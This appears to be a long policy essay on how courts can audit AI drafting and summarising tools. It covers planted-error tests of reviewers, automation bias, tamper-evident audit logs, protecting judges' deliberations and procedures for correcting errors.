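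The comparison could miss a benefit that reached every case, for instance if the programme led judges to write all their drafts more carefully. But the results of appeals don't suggest a high standard overall. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had declared free of error, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of them. Meanwhile, the Board was telling Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. Veterans tend to appeal the weaker decisions, and a remand often means that the reasons were inadequate, not that the result was wrong, so the true error rate was probably much lower than three-quarters. Even so, it is hard to believe that the reviewers were finding most of the errors that mattered.

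Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme failed largely by design. The reviewers were supposed to find errors, but every error they found lowered the accuracy figure that the Board reported to its funders, so the Board counted errors very leniently. David Ames, who co-wrote the study, had run the review office and had come to suspect that its work was not helping veterans.

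The problems continued after the study. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) gave Congress the findings of its audit office, the Government Accountability Office. Reviewers were counting only errors that they considered "undebatable", and most of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. Inadequate reasoning is usually debatable, yet it accounted for about three-quarters of the reasons for remands. Judges could ignore the reviewers' memos, and nobody tracked whether they corrected the errors. In 2022 the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the Board's newer appeals process, or 8.1%. The large sample makes this a precise estimate of how often drafts contained errors that the reviewers considered undebatable, but not of how often they contained errors of any kind.

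### Audits that lead to corrections

A court system could avoid much of this by having people outside the unit define an error, and by publishing that definition with the results. The main published figures should be how many errors the auditors found, how many the court has corrected and how many remain open. An auditor who finds more errors then looks useful instead of embarrassing. For each error, somebody has to record a correction or a reason for not correcting it.

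The standard needs testing too. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest comparing it with appeal outcomes. If higher courts overturn cases that passed an audit as often as unaudited cases, the standard is probably too lenient. Most court systems have too few appeals to detect any but a large difference, so a smaller court system could mix 20 closed files with planted errors into the auditors' work. If the auditors miss eight of them and report an error rate of 2%, the true rate is probably about 3.3%. Repeating this every year would also show whether the auditors are becoming more lenient, which Ho, Marcus and Ray say can happen without any formal change to the rules.

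An audit before the judgment can prevent harm, but it brings an official close to telling a judge how to decide. A reasonable compromise is for auditors to raise factual problems before the judgment, such as a missing letter or a citation that doesn't exist, and to leave disagreements about legal reasoning until the case is closed.

### Auditing the tool without grading the judge

An audit of AI outputs can easily turn into an audit of the people who use them. In the early 1980s, the US Social Security Administration ran a review programme that targeted judges who were especially inclined to grant disability benefits. The programme led to lawsuits and a political backlash that ended it. Judges who suspect that an AI audit is really about them have good reason not to report the tool's mistakes, or to go back to a private chatbot that nobody audits.

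The auditors should therefore score the tool's original draft, before the judge's edits, without seeing the judge's name. They can separately count how many of the tool's errors remained in the signed decision. For example, if a drafting tool made 12 material errors in 300 drafts and five remained after the judges' review, the tool's error rate was 4% and the judges caught seven of the 12. Both numbers are worth publishing for the court system as a whole. A table of individual judges would be intrusive, and it would also be unfair because a judge with ten audited drafts would probably have had no errors to catch.

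## Organising the judge's review

In that last example, the judges caught seven of the drafting tool's 12 errors. Most court systems rely on their judges to catch more. England and Wales has the plainest rule, set out in the October 2026 position statement by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. Rose reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. Under guidance from a year earlier, judges must also read the underlying documents themselves, according to Burges Salmon's *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office holders*.

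The rule requires almost no paperwork, and it assigns the review to someone who can reject the output. But it doesn't define a review, so a judge can comply by skimming a draft for two minutes or by spending an hour comparing it with the file. If "verify" means checking against the source, verifying the transcript of a five-hour hearing takes five hours of listening, and the tool saves very little time. Judges will therefore decide for themselves how much to check, and the court won't know how many errors they catch.

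### What judges notice

People mostly notice an error when they already know the right answer or look it up. In 2023 Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). A reviewer who already knows the answer is in about the best position to catch errors, but also saves the least work by using a tool. A judge who reads a summary because she has had no time for the 400-page file is in a much worse position to catch them.

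Good prose makes errors harder to see. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test of language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examiners found rulings with the wrong judicial panel, misplaced reasoning and a nonexistent legal provision. Yet the rulings by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they write at least as well, so the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

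Judges have missed errors in real rulings too. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings, and attributes this to automation bias.

Reviewers may also be selective about which advice they accept. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* describes an experiment in which civil servants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An error that fits a prejudice might therefore get past a reviewer who catches other errors.

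A judge who sees one case at a time will rarely notice a systematic fault. If a tool keeps suggesting £2,000 for injuries that usually bring £2,500, each suggestion looks reasonable on its own.

### Banks and Green on human oversight

The AI Act requires oversight of high-risk tools, and a court may assign this job to the judges who use them. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases in this role and concludes that the job is too big for them alone. Banks still wants judges involved, but in a different way.

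The Act's list of tasks supports that conclusion because it includes monitoring how the system operates, as *EU AI Act human oversight* notes. A judge with a full list of hearings can check the draft in front of her, but she can't see what the tool is doing in other courtrooms. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues that judges may lack full control over these systems and proposes dedicated oversight bodies. A central technical unit could serve as such a body.

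Green (2022) makes a more radical argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 such policies, 23 of them laws or bills, and compared what they require of people with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggested that people can't reliably meet those requirements. Green argues that such policies then do harm by making faulty tools look safe enough to adopt.

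*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. Suppose a ministry adopts a drafting tool that has done badly in tests, and answers critics by saying that a judge will review every draft. If somebody then loses a home because of an invented fact, officials could point out that a judge signed the decision. Brazil's rules come close to this illusion by putting supervised drafting in the low-risk tier.

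Green's alternative has two stages. An agency must first explain in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm at all, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public can then read this report, and the agency can't use the algorithm until the report has passed a democratic review.

For courts, this adds another long document, and a vote by politicians on judges' software could threaten judicial independence. But a court could keep the central requirement without the long document or the vote. It could refuse to count the judge's review of a tool's output as a safeguard until somebody has measured how many of that tool's errors reviewers catch, a result that would fit on one page.

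Green's pessimism about reviewers also needs some qualification, because later studies are more mixed.

### Two opposite mistakes

A reviewer can accept bad advice or reject good advice, and a single accuracy figure combines the two errors. Suppose judges working alone answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 880 of 1,000 cases, and a tool does so in 900. When the judges use the tool, they follow 882 of its 900 correct recommendations and reject 60 of its 100 wrong ones, so they are right in 942 cases, more than either the judges or the tool alone.

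Suppose the judges reject only 20 of the tool's 100 wrong recommendations. They are still right in 902 cases, which is higher than their old score. The court administration could truthfully announce that accuracy had improved, although the review had missed 80% of the tool's errors. Those 80 errors might also have one cause and affect one group of people, such as tenants with handwritten leases. A court therefore has to keep separate counts of the wrong recommendations judges accept and the right ones they reject.

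### Risk scores in real courts

Risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime, have been studied the longest. Most come from simple statistical formulas. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed this research, nearly all of it American, and found that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

The first randomised trial in a working court tested a score called the Public Safety Assessment, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrong decisions about reoffending did not differ significantly from the control group's.

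Judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how far they deferred to them. The trial also doesn't show that judges rejected good advice. In their analysis of it, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations alone had a higher error rate than the judges and called for cash bail too often.

In Virginia, ignoring a sentencing tool's advice may have done more harm. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison, fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. In practice, judges often departed from the advice, and its influence declined over time. These departures tended to lengthen Black defendants' sentences.

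Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The override rate alone therefore doesn't prove whether a review works.

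Older before-and-after studies are a little more favourable to the scores. A meta-analysis of 22 such studies (Viljoen and colleagues, 2019) found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias. That seems fair for risk scores, but it may not hold for text. A judge who disregards a score still has the whole file in front of her, while one who disregards a summary has to read 400 pages.

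### Law students and debt cases

A recent experiment with a language model comes closer to the work of a court. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles where the defendant never responded. The court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year, and its staff lawyers have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

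The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment without AI. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed amendment before judgment. Human review was therefore already missing many defects before AI was introduced.

They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it searches the case file, extracts the relevant quotes and tables, and discards any that it can't find in the original documents. It then writes a recommendation with links to the quotes. This prevents invented quotes, although the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real one.

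The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were right about 6% more often on the average requirement and needed 26% less time. Five of the seven requirements had any defects to find, and the published rates translate into these counts:

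| What the students had to check | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Whether the request matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance when the first lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Who has owned the debt since | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Across the five requirements, the students found 75 of 89 defects with the assistant and 67 without it. Six of the eight additional defects came from one requirement. The assistant mainly helped by reducing false alarms, where students objected to valid claims, from roughly 130 to 70.

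Students who used the assistant showed some automation bias. They caught most of its mistakes, but when it was wrong they tended to do slightly worse than students without it. The gains from correct advice outweighed these losses.

This is encouraging, but with large reservations. The students were new to the work, whereas court staff have handled hundreds of cases and may rely on the tool more or less than beginners do. The students also had more than twice the usual time. And the questions had definite answers somewhere in about 55 pages, which makes the answers much easier to check than a judgement about whether a witness was believable.

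### Forming a view before opening the draft

A judge can guard against a persuasive AI draft by forming her own view before reading it. In a small claim, she would read the claim and the defence, write down the likely result and the two or three facts behind it, and then open the draft. A private note that takes two minutes is enough. If the draft differs from the note, she goes back to the documents on that point.

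Without the note, she can't easily tell later which ideas were hers. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, had a similar worry about witness statements. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that checking the final text for obvious errors won't show whether AI influenced its substance, for instance by choosing which events to emphasise.

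Birss finishes a judgment and then asks the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). The chatbot isn't always right, but its mistakes can enter the judgment only if he accepts them. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that he has described the same order for anonymisation, in which the judge writes the judgment as usual and the AI then suggests changes. This order offers less protection in anonymisation because the dangerous error is a name the AI misses.

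The order is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In a laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People seem to keep their first views, which protects a judge from a bad draft but may also lead her to dismiss a good one. Worledge and colleagues did not ask students to decide first, so their experiment doesn't show whether that would have helped.

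### Linking each statement to its page

Every factual statement in a summary or draft should link to its source page, with the relevant passage highlighted. A reviewer will often skip checking a payment date if she has to search the file for it, but she probably will check if the passage is one click away.

This step has better support. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which free-form explanations of an AI's answer made people rely more on wrong answers, while explanations that let people verify the answer reduced this overreliance. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting in the original text cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the debt study, everyone who got recommendations also got links, so nobody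 knows how much of the gain came from the links.

Links don't help the judge notice omissions, such as the missing doctor's letter. A simple remedy would be an automatic list of the documents that the summary never cites. If the summary cites 14 of the 19 documents in a file, the judge opens the other five. Producing the list doesn't require a language model, and it would have included the letter. The list won't help if the summary cites a document but leaves out the paragraph that matters, so for important cases the English rule that judges read the documents themselves is still safer.

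### Checking the facts that decide the case

No reviewer can check everything with equal care. In a judgment about unpaid rent, the spelling of the landlord's street matters much less than the date the tenant reported the broken boiler. Before approving a draft, the judge could list the facts, usually three to six, that would change the result if wrong, and compare each with its source. If the draft relies on a precedent, one of these checks is to open the precedent and read the passage.

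A standard checklist is a promising but unproven aid for reviewing repetitive cases. An audit of 92 randomly sampled requests in Los Angeles found six with defects serious enough to bar judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements audited. Students working without AI, who had an explicit checklist and more time, rejected requests with such defects 73% of the time. Worledge and colleagues think the checklist may have raised accuracy by itself, but their experiment did not separate its effect from that of the extra time.

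The researchers' assistants took an average of 14.1 minutes to apply the full guidelines to a case. For 30,000 cases a year, that would be about 7,000 hours, compared with 2,000 hours at the present four minutes per case. The difference is the work of about three full-time reviewers, which the largest trial court in the United States can afford. By the study's figures, the AI assistant saved students about a minute and a half per case. If a court uses that time to raise the quota of cases, it gives up much of the reason for having a reviewer.

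Before releasing the tool, the court should time a few dozen careful reviews and set workloads accordingly. If a proper check of a draft takes 12 minutes and the judge's schedule allows five, the court can hire more people, limit the tool to simpler cases or leave it switched off, but it shouldn't treat a five-minute review as verification.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors can test reviewers as well as auditors. Someone in the central technical unit takes correct AI outputs from closed cases and changes one material fact in each, for example by deleting a "not" or moving a deadline by a month. Reviewers then check these outputs together with unaltered ones. Without the unaltered ones, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

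Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%. With a sample this small, the true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%. If the tool makes material errors in 4% of the 5,000 drafts it produces each year, about 60 of those 200 errors will remain in signed decisions, with a plausible range of 38 to 88. The court can use this estimate to decide whether that many errors is acceptable, which it couldn't do if it only required judges to review drafts.

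Reviewers should mark each error they find, because an error's absence from a ruling does not show that anyone noticed it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) reports a test in which AI models played judges and received a lawyer's argument with a planted error. The error made it into only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but under ordinary instructions the models openly corrected it just 9% of the time. The low adoption rate could not show whether they had checked the record or simply remembered the case. People may behave differently, but scoring their reviews raises the same problem, since a judge might leave out a false sentence because it was dull.

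Planting errors in live drafts would be the most realistic test, but if the software failed to remove one, the court would have put a false fact in a judgment. For clerks who check transcripts or summaries, the unit can mix closed files containing planted errors into the ordinary queue. Judges would recognise a closed case more easily, so a test session twice a year is more practical for them. They will know it is a test and probably take more care than usual, so if they catch 60% of the errors in the session, they probably catch fewer in their ordinary work.

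The unit could also give different reviewers the same planted error but vary the defendant's name. If reviewers miss a false criminal record more often when the defendant has a foreign name, they are accepting errors that fit a stereotype, and the court can respond by requiring them to check the criminal record. As with audits of the tool, the court should publish the results for the whole system and never for individual judges.

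This is a sound way to measure review, but it is less certain to make reviewers more careful. A judge who handles 300 drafts a year from a tool with a 1% error rate will encounter about three errors, and it is hard to keep looking for something so rare. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The experience may have taught them to check, but students who check more will also find more fabrications.

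### When checks on the tool can replace review of each output

Some reviews take too much time for the few errors they catch. Suppose a tool writes 20,000 hearing notices a year and gets 0.1% of them wrong. A clerk who spends a minute checking each notice will work for 333 hours. If she catches half of the 20 errors, that is about 33 hours for each error caught. A program that compares every notice with the court calendar could find nearly all of the errors overnight. By contrast, with the drafting tool above, a ten-minute review that catches 70% of the errors takes about six hours for each error found, and any of those errors could make somebody lose a case.

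*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) reports that an expert group advising the European Commission before the AI Act thought intensive testing might make up for weaker human supervision. The US National Center for State Courts asks for general supervision of minimal-risk uses such as meeting notes, but active verification of legal research and draft opinions, according to R Street Institute's table of its categories. India's draft would allow class verification for some administrative tools. The English rule makes no such distinction within judicial work.

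A court could safely stop reviewing each output if four conditions hold:

- the unit has measured a very low material error rate on the court's own cases, and sample audits continue;
- an automatic check, or a person with the means and a reason to look, would notice an error before it did harm;
- the court can fully reverse the effects of an error;
- somebody can suspend the tool the same day.

Keyword search would usually qualify for lighter oversight, and so would hearing notices outside bail and protection cases. Draft decisions, urgency rankings and summaries that a judge relies on would not qualify, however well they did in tests, because an error in them can decide a case before anyone notices it.

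Many tools would fail the first condition because nobody has published a measurement. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) counted 45 AI and data tools in use or development in the UK's civil, family and administrative justice systems, and found public evaluations of only a small minority.

If a planted-error test shows that reviewers catch only 10% of a tool's errors, dropping the review would lose little, but the tool may still be unsafe. Since the tool is already running almost unreviewed, the court should ask whether it would have approved the tool with no review at all. If not, it has to improve the review or withdraw the tool.

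The permission should also lapse whenever the supplier changes the model. Clerks would go back to checking each output until the unit has repeated its tests, which might take a week for hearing notices.

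## Keeping logs that help to find errors

A court that resumes checking notices after a model change has to know which model produced each notice. Staff could record this on forms, and some rules call for this. The Supreme Court of India's draft would require a declaration, in a set format, for any AI use that a court itself initiates. If a court system produced 20,000 AI summaries a year and each declaration took three minutes, staff would spend 1,000 hours a year on declarations. The declarations would also contain only what people remembered and chose to write.

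An audit log can hold the same information without taking up anyone's time. It can replace declarations, registers of individual uses and most usage statistics, but not a form for recording reasons, such as an officer's reason for skipping a check under India's draft.

### An example entry

This invented entry records an AI summary of a custody file with 19 documents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
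| Case | FAM-2026-01183 |
| User | U-4471 (a code; the court stores the name elsewhere) |
| Tool and model version | Summary tool 3.2, model of 2 November 2026 |
| Source files | Documents 1–11 and 13–19; document 12 rejected as unreadable |
| Instruction | Standard instruction 4, "Summarise for hearing"; nothing added |
| Output | Summary S-90322, three pages |
| User's edits | Date of separation changed from 3 May to 13 May; one paragraph deleted |
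| Time | 9 November 2026: requested 09:14, opened 09:20, saved 09:41 |
| Output used? | Yes, saved to the judge's hearing notes |

Document 12 is a bad phone photo of a doctor's letter about one parent's relapse. The tool should have warned the judge on screen, but even if it didn't, the log entry shows that the letter never reached the model. The entry points to the files and the summary instead of copying them, so the log doesn't become a second case file.

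One entry is of limited use. The unit learns more by searching thousands of them, and three questions show how.

A log that records the model version behind each summary, and whether a judge used it, helps staff find the cases that a faulty version may have affected. Suppose the supplier admits that the 2 November version ignores text inside tables. The unit filters the log by version and finds 640 summaries. Judges used 410 of them, so staff can check those first.

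A search of the logs can show which documents the tool fails to read. It might find 900 rejected documents in a month, 700 of them handwritten. Each judge would have seen one or two and blamed a bad scan, but together they point to a systematic fault with handwriting that mostly affects people without lawyers.

Searching the logs for repeated corrections finds errors that users fixed by hand and never reported. If users normally correct about ten dates a month and the number jumps to 60, the tool has probably started misreading dates. Some edits only change the style, so somebody should read a few before reporting a problem.

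The searches take minutes, but a log that nobody searches gives no more control than a file of signed declarations. The unit could schedule the searches weekly, send the results to a named person, and draw its audit samples from the same log.

### Logging rules in the EU and Brazil

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor it. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. From December 2027 a court will therefore need logs for a program that drafts small-claims decisions, but not for one that transcribes hearings.

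Six months is a short time to keep logs. The second faulty Form E was online for 20 months before anyone reported it, so a six-month log would have covered less than a third of that time.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The provider of a drafting tool could comply with a log that omits the judge's edits and whether she used the output, which are among the most useful fields for finding errors.

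The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is meant to supply the detail. It went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which had just reached its final draft, provides the technical foundation. The European standard connects that foundation to the Act, so that providers who follow the European standard can claim a presumption of conformity. Neither standard was final in June, and a court that buys a tool before they are should write the log fields it wants into the contract.

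The draft improves on the Act's six months by requiring that, if a possible harm is irreversible, the logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. It also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, which would cover an urgent application that nobody opens. But its definition of traceability under Article 12 has little to do with accuracy. The logs must let the provider or an authority verify that the system worked like the version originally released and stayed within its intended purpose. A summary tool can meet both conditions even if it omits the doctor's letter.

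Under the 2025 resolution of Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça, a court's internal system must automatically record when a judge uses generative AI to help write a judicial act, whatever the risk category. The records are for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The judge may choose whether to mention the use in the decision. A separate article requires usage logs to clearly label anything a tool produces automatically.

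These two rules create a record that somebody used AI, but they don't require courts to record the model version, the source files or the edits. A court could therefore comply and still be unable to list the cases in which a faulty version was used. Case systems must display the versions in use, but a list of current versions doesn't show which one was used in an earlier case. High-risk tools need fuller logs where technically possible, so that people can assess accuracy and look for discrimination and misuse. They also need a record of how much human supervision contributed to the results. These duties don't apply to summaries and supervised drafting, which are low-risk uses.

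However, the resolution also requires AI systems that courts buy to offer an option not to store users' questions and instructions, or to delete them. This protects judges' privacy, but without those records an auditor may be unable to tell whether the tool or the instruction caused an error.

### How chained codes reveal tampering

A log may become evidence against the people who keep it. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes a Bulgarian case from 2025 in which a customer sued a bank over a phishing fraud. The Sofia District Court admitted log files and automatic messages as evidence, and some of the data came from the bank. In a dispute over a faulty summary, the court administration, like the bank, would control the log and have a reason to alter it in its own favor.

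Chained hashes make later changes visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In a chain, each entry also contains the code of the entry before it. These codes are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Code of previous entry | Code of this entry |
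|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, tool produces summary S-90322 | None | 7F3A |
| 2 | 09:41, judge saves the summary and uses it | 7F3A | C21D |
| 3 | 10:05, tool produces summary S-90323 | C21D | 09BE |

Suppose an official later learns that S-90322 was faulty and changes entry 2 to "judge discards the summary". The altered entry's code is now 5E80, but entry 3 still contains C21D, so the two no longer match. The official can hide the mismatch by putting 5E80 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's own code from 09BE to, say, A417.

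A program could quickly recalculate a whole chain like this, so the court also needs a record kept elsewhere. Every evening it could send the latest code to somebody outside its control, such as the bar association. If the bar received 09BE and the log now produces A417, somebody has changed an entry. The bar can't learn anything about the cases from the code alone. The VeritasChain Standards Organization, which promotes its own logging standard, combines chained hashes with outside records in a similar way.

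The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and it can't reveal uses that were never logged. A court can erase an old entry's text, and the later entries will still match if the court keeps the erased entry's code.

### What a log misses

If document 12 had been readable and the tool had left out the relapse, the entry would have listed all 19 documents and looked the same as the entry for a summary with no errors. An auditor could still find the omission by comparing the letter with the summary, but nothing in the log would lead them to this entry among 20,000.

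Unapproved tools leave no entry in the log. In a 2026 survey of 112 US federal judges, more than 60% had used at least one of a set of popular AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22% did so daily or weekly (Wu, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*). Some of these tools were presumably approved, but *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* (Sawicki, 2026) describes unwritten policies in some courts that amount to "don't ask, don't tell". Brazil asks judges with private subscriptions to report their use to the court, so these judges still have to fill in the form that the log was supposed to replace.

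A court can estimate this gap with an anonymous survey. If 60 of its 100 judges say they use AI every week and the log shows 25 weekly users, at least 35 are probably using AI that the log doesn't record. Judges may not answer, though. A survey of 135 judges in San Diego County had a response rate of only 10% to 12%, and most were unwilling to discuss their AI use, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026).

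The log also doesn't record the judge's reasoning. In the example, 21 minutes passed between opening the summary and saving it. The judge may have spent them comparing it with the file, or she may have taken a phone call. If she saved a draft without edits, it may have been excellent, or she may not have read it. The times in the log are a much weaker test of review than planted errors. Only extreme values mean much, since nobody checks a six-page draft in 20 seconds. If a third of all drafts went out that fast, the court system would need to know, but many judges would hate for anyone to collect those figures.

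### Secrecy of deliberation and monitoring of judges

They would have good reasons. Judges deliberate in private so that they can try out ideas, including bad ones, and change their minds. They now do some of that thinking in instructions to a chatbot. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu that before a hearing he might ask an AI tool for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. This is ordinary preparation, but a plaintiff who saw only the request for weaknesses in the log might conclude that the judge had already sided with the defendant. On a panel of three judges, saved drafts could reveal who wanted to decide the case differently.

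If a ministry runs the courts' computers, a technician with access to the log could read a judge's unfinished reasoning in a case against that ministry.

Senior judges could misuse the log without giving any orders. A court president could see who works slowly, who rejects the tool's suggestions and who tends to award more than it suggests. If judges believed that promotion depended on those figures, some would start agreeing with the tool, which would weaken the review the log was meant to check, and others would go back to private chatbots.

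India's draft bans the use of AI for surveillance or continuous monitoring of judges unless a law specifically authorises it. It also bans any AI use that may compromise the secrecy of deliberations, but it permits analytical tools for "court performance assessment". A program that searched the logs for unusually slow judges might arguably count as either banned monitoring or permitted assessment.

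For much of what courts do with AI, the objection has little force. A legal-aid calculator, a hearing transcript and a list of urgent applications contain no deliberation, so the unit can log them in full. For research, summaries and drafting, the court should divide each entry into parts:

| Part of the entry | Who may see it | When the court deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Case, version, source files, times, whether the judge used the output | The unit's auditors | When nobody can reopen the case |
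| The tool's output | Auditors, for sampled cases and suspected faults | When nobody can reopen the case |
| The judge's own instructions and edits | The judge; auditors only after judgment, for a sampled case or a suspected fault | Six months after judgment |
| The list that matches codes to names | A judge with no say over careers or workloads | Together with the instructions and edits |

Most of the protection comes from giving each group separate access to the log. Auditors can find every case that used a faulty version without reading any instructions. A program can count corrected dates and amounts before the court deletes the edits, so the unit can still see the pattern of corrections without keeping the text. Court presidents and ministries get only totals. The judiciary should hold the passwords and encryption keys itself, and the system should record each time someone views the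 log. India's draft usefully limits access to personal data in AI systems to people who need it and requires a yearly review of who has access.

Pseudonyms don't always hide a judge's identity. If a court has only one family judge, the case number identifies her whatever code the log uses. Totals should therefore cover at least ten or so judges, and small courts should appear only as part of a larger group.

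Keeping instructions for only a short time is safer because nobody can leak or misuse deleted text, but some faults are discovered after the instructions are gone. Standard instructions reduce this problem because those like "Summarise for hearing" reveal nothing about the judge's thinking, so the log can keep them indefinitely. Only what the judge typed herself has to be deleted.

The last safeguard is a ban on using the logs in discipline, promotion or workload decisions. Brazil's resolution provides only part of this protection. The national committee monitors breaches of the AI rules "without disciplinary character", but may pass its findings to the body responsible for acting on them.

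A full ban would protect some judges who sign drafts without reading them, but this seems acceptable because serious cases usually leave other evidence. False citations, for example, are visible in the order itself. Saxena reports that in March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. For suspected crimes, such as selling a draft judgment, an independent judge could authorise access to specific log entries.

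A future government or court president could still change these rules, and judges know it. The unit should therefore leave out any field it has never used to find an error. If judges still stop using the approved tool, the court would do better to stop recording their instructions to it and keep the rest of the log. The court would be unable to explain some errors, but it could still identify a faulty version of the tool.

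### Access for parties and appeal courts

A court can tell parties that it used AI without showing them the log. Some judges disclose their use of AI in general terms. National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift* describes a statement published by a Madison County judge, which lists what she uses AI for and what she never delegates to it. Readers can learn her general practice from the statement, but not whether the tool was given a particular exhibit.

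A party who asks should get the log entry for any transcript, ranking or calculation in their own case. An applicant whose request for a protection order waited three weeks needs to know when the program ranked it and when somebody first opened it.

For a judge's summary, the list of source files is worth sharing with the parties too. The parent who relied on document 12 would recognise at once that the doctor's letter was missing, while an auditor might never open that file. The list shows what the tool received without revealing what the judge thought of it. It is harder to decide whether to share the summary itself. A party could spot omissions that nobody else would, but the summary resembles a clerk's private memo, and lawyers might start litigating its wording instead of the judgment's. The judge's instructions and edits should stay secret.

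Linna and Linna argue that every step of a legal decision must be open to scrutiny by the parties, appeal courts and the public. Published reasons can satisfy most of this requirement. If a judgment relies on a false fact or an invented precedent, the appeal court can correct the error without knowing whether the judge, a clerk or a program made it.

Sometimes the judge's written reasons won't settle the matter, for example when they never mention an important exhibit and the losing party suspects that the judge read only a summary. The appeal court could then ask a judge outside the case a narrow question, such as whether the AI tool received the exhibit. That judge would check the log entry and report only the answer.

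Log data still needs context. Bankova and Dimitrov recount that Bulgaria's Constitutional Court refused to rely on data from voting machines without the matching official records. When parties dispute a transcript, Bulgarian courts must obtain the original recording and let them listen to it.

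## Correcting errors and reopening cases

A disputed transcript is fairly easy to correct, because somebody has already complained and the recording shows who is right. Many other errors draw no complaint, so the court has to find the affected people itself. Handling these errors takes little paperwork if staff know beforehand who will act, how quickly, and what would make them switch the tool off.

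### From first suspicion to remedy

Suppose that eight weeks ago the monthly income limit for legal aid rose from €1,400 to €1,500. The calculator still uses the old limit and has wrongly refused 30 people a week since then.

1. **Report.** A clerk notices a refusal for a man who earns €1,450. She sends the central technical unit the name of the tool, the case number, the wrong result, the right one, and how she knows. This takes two minutes because the audit log holds the rest, and she doesn't have to explain the cause.
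2. **Severity.** The same day, a duty officer in the unit asks whether the error could change a result, whether it could be repeating, and whether anyone is about to suffer from it. An isolated slip goes back to the court for correction. This one is probably repeating, since a wrong limit gives a wrong answer every time.
3. **Suspension.** The officer switches the calculator off in every court.
4. **Fallback.** Clerks work out eligibility by hand from the statute.
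5. **Tracing.** The unit searches the log for refusals since the limit rose where the income was between €1,400 and €1,500. It finds 240.
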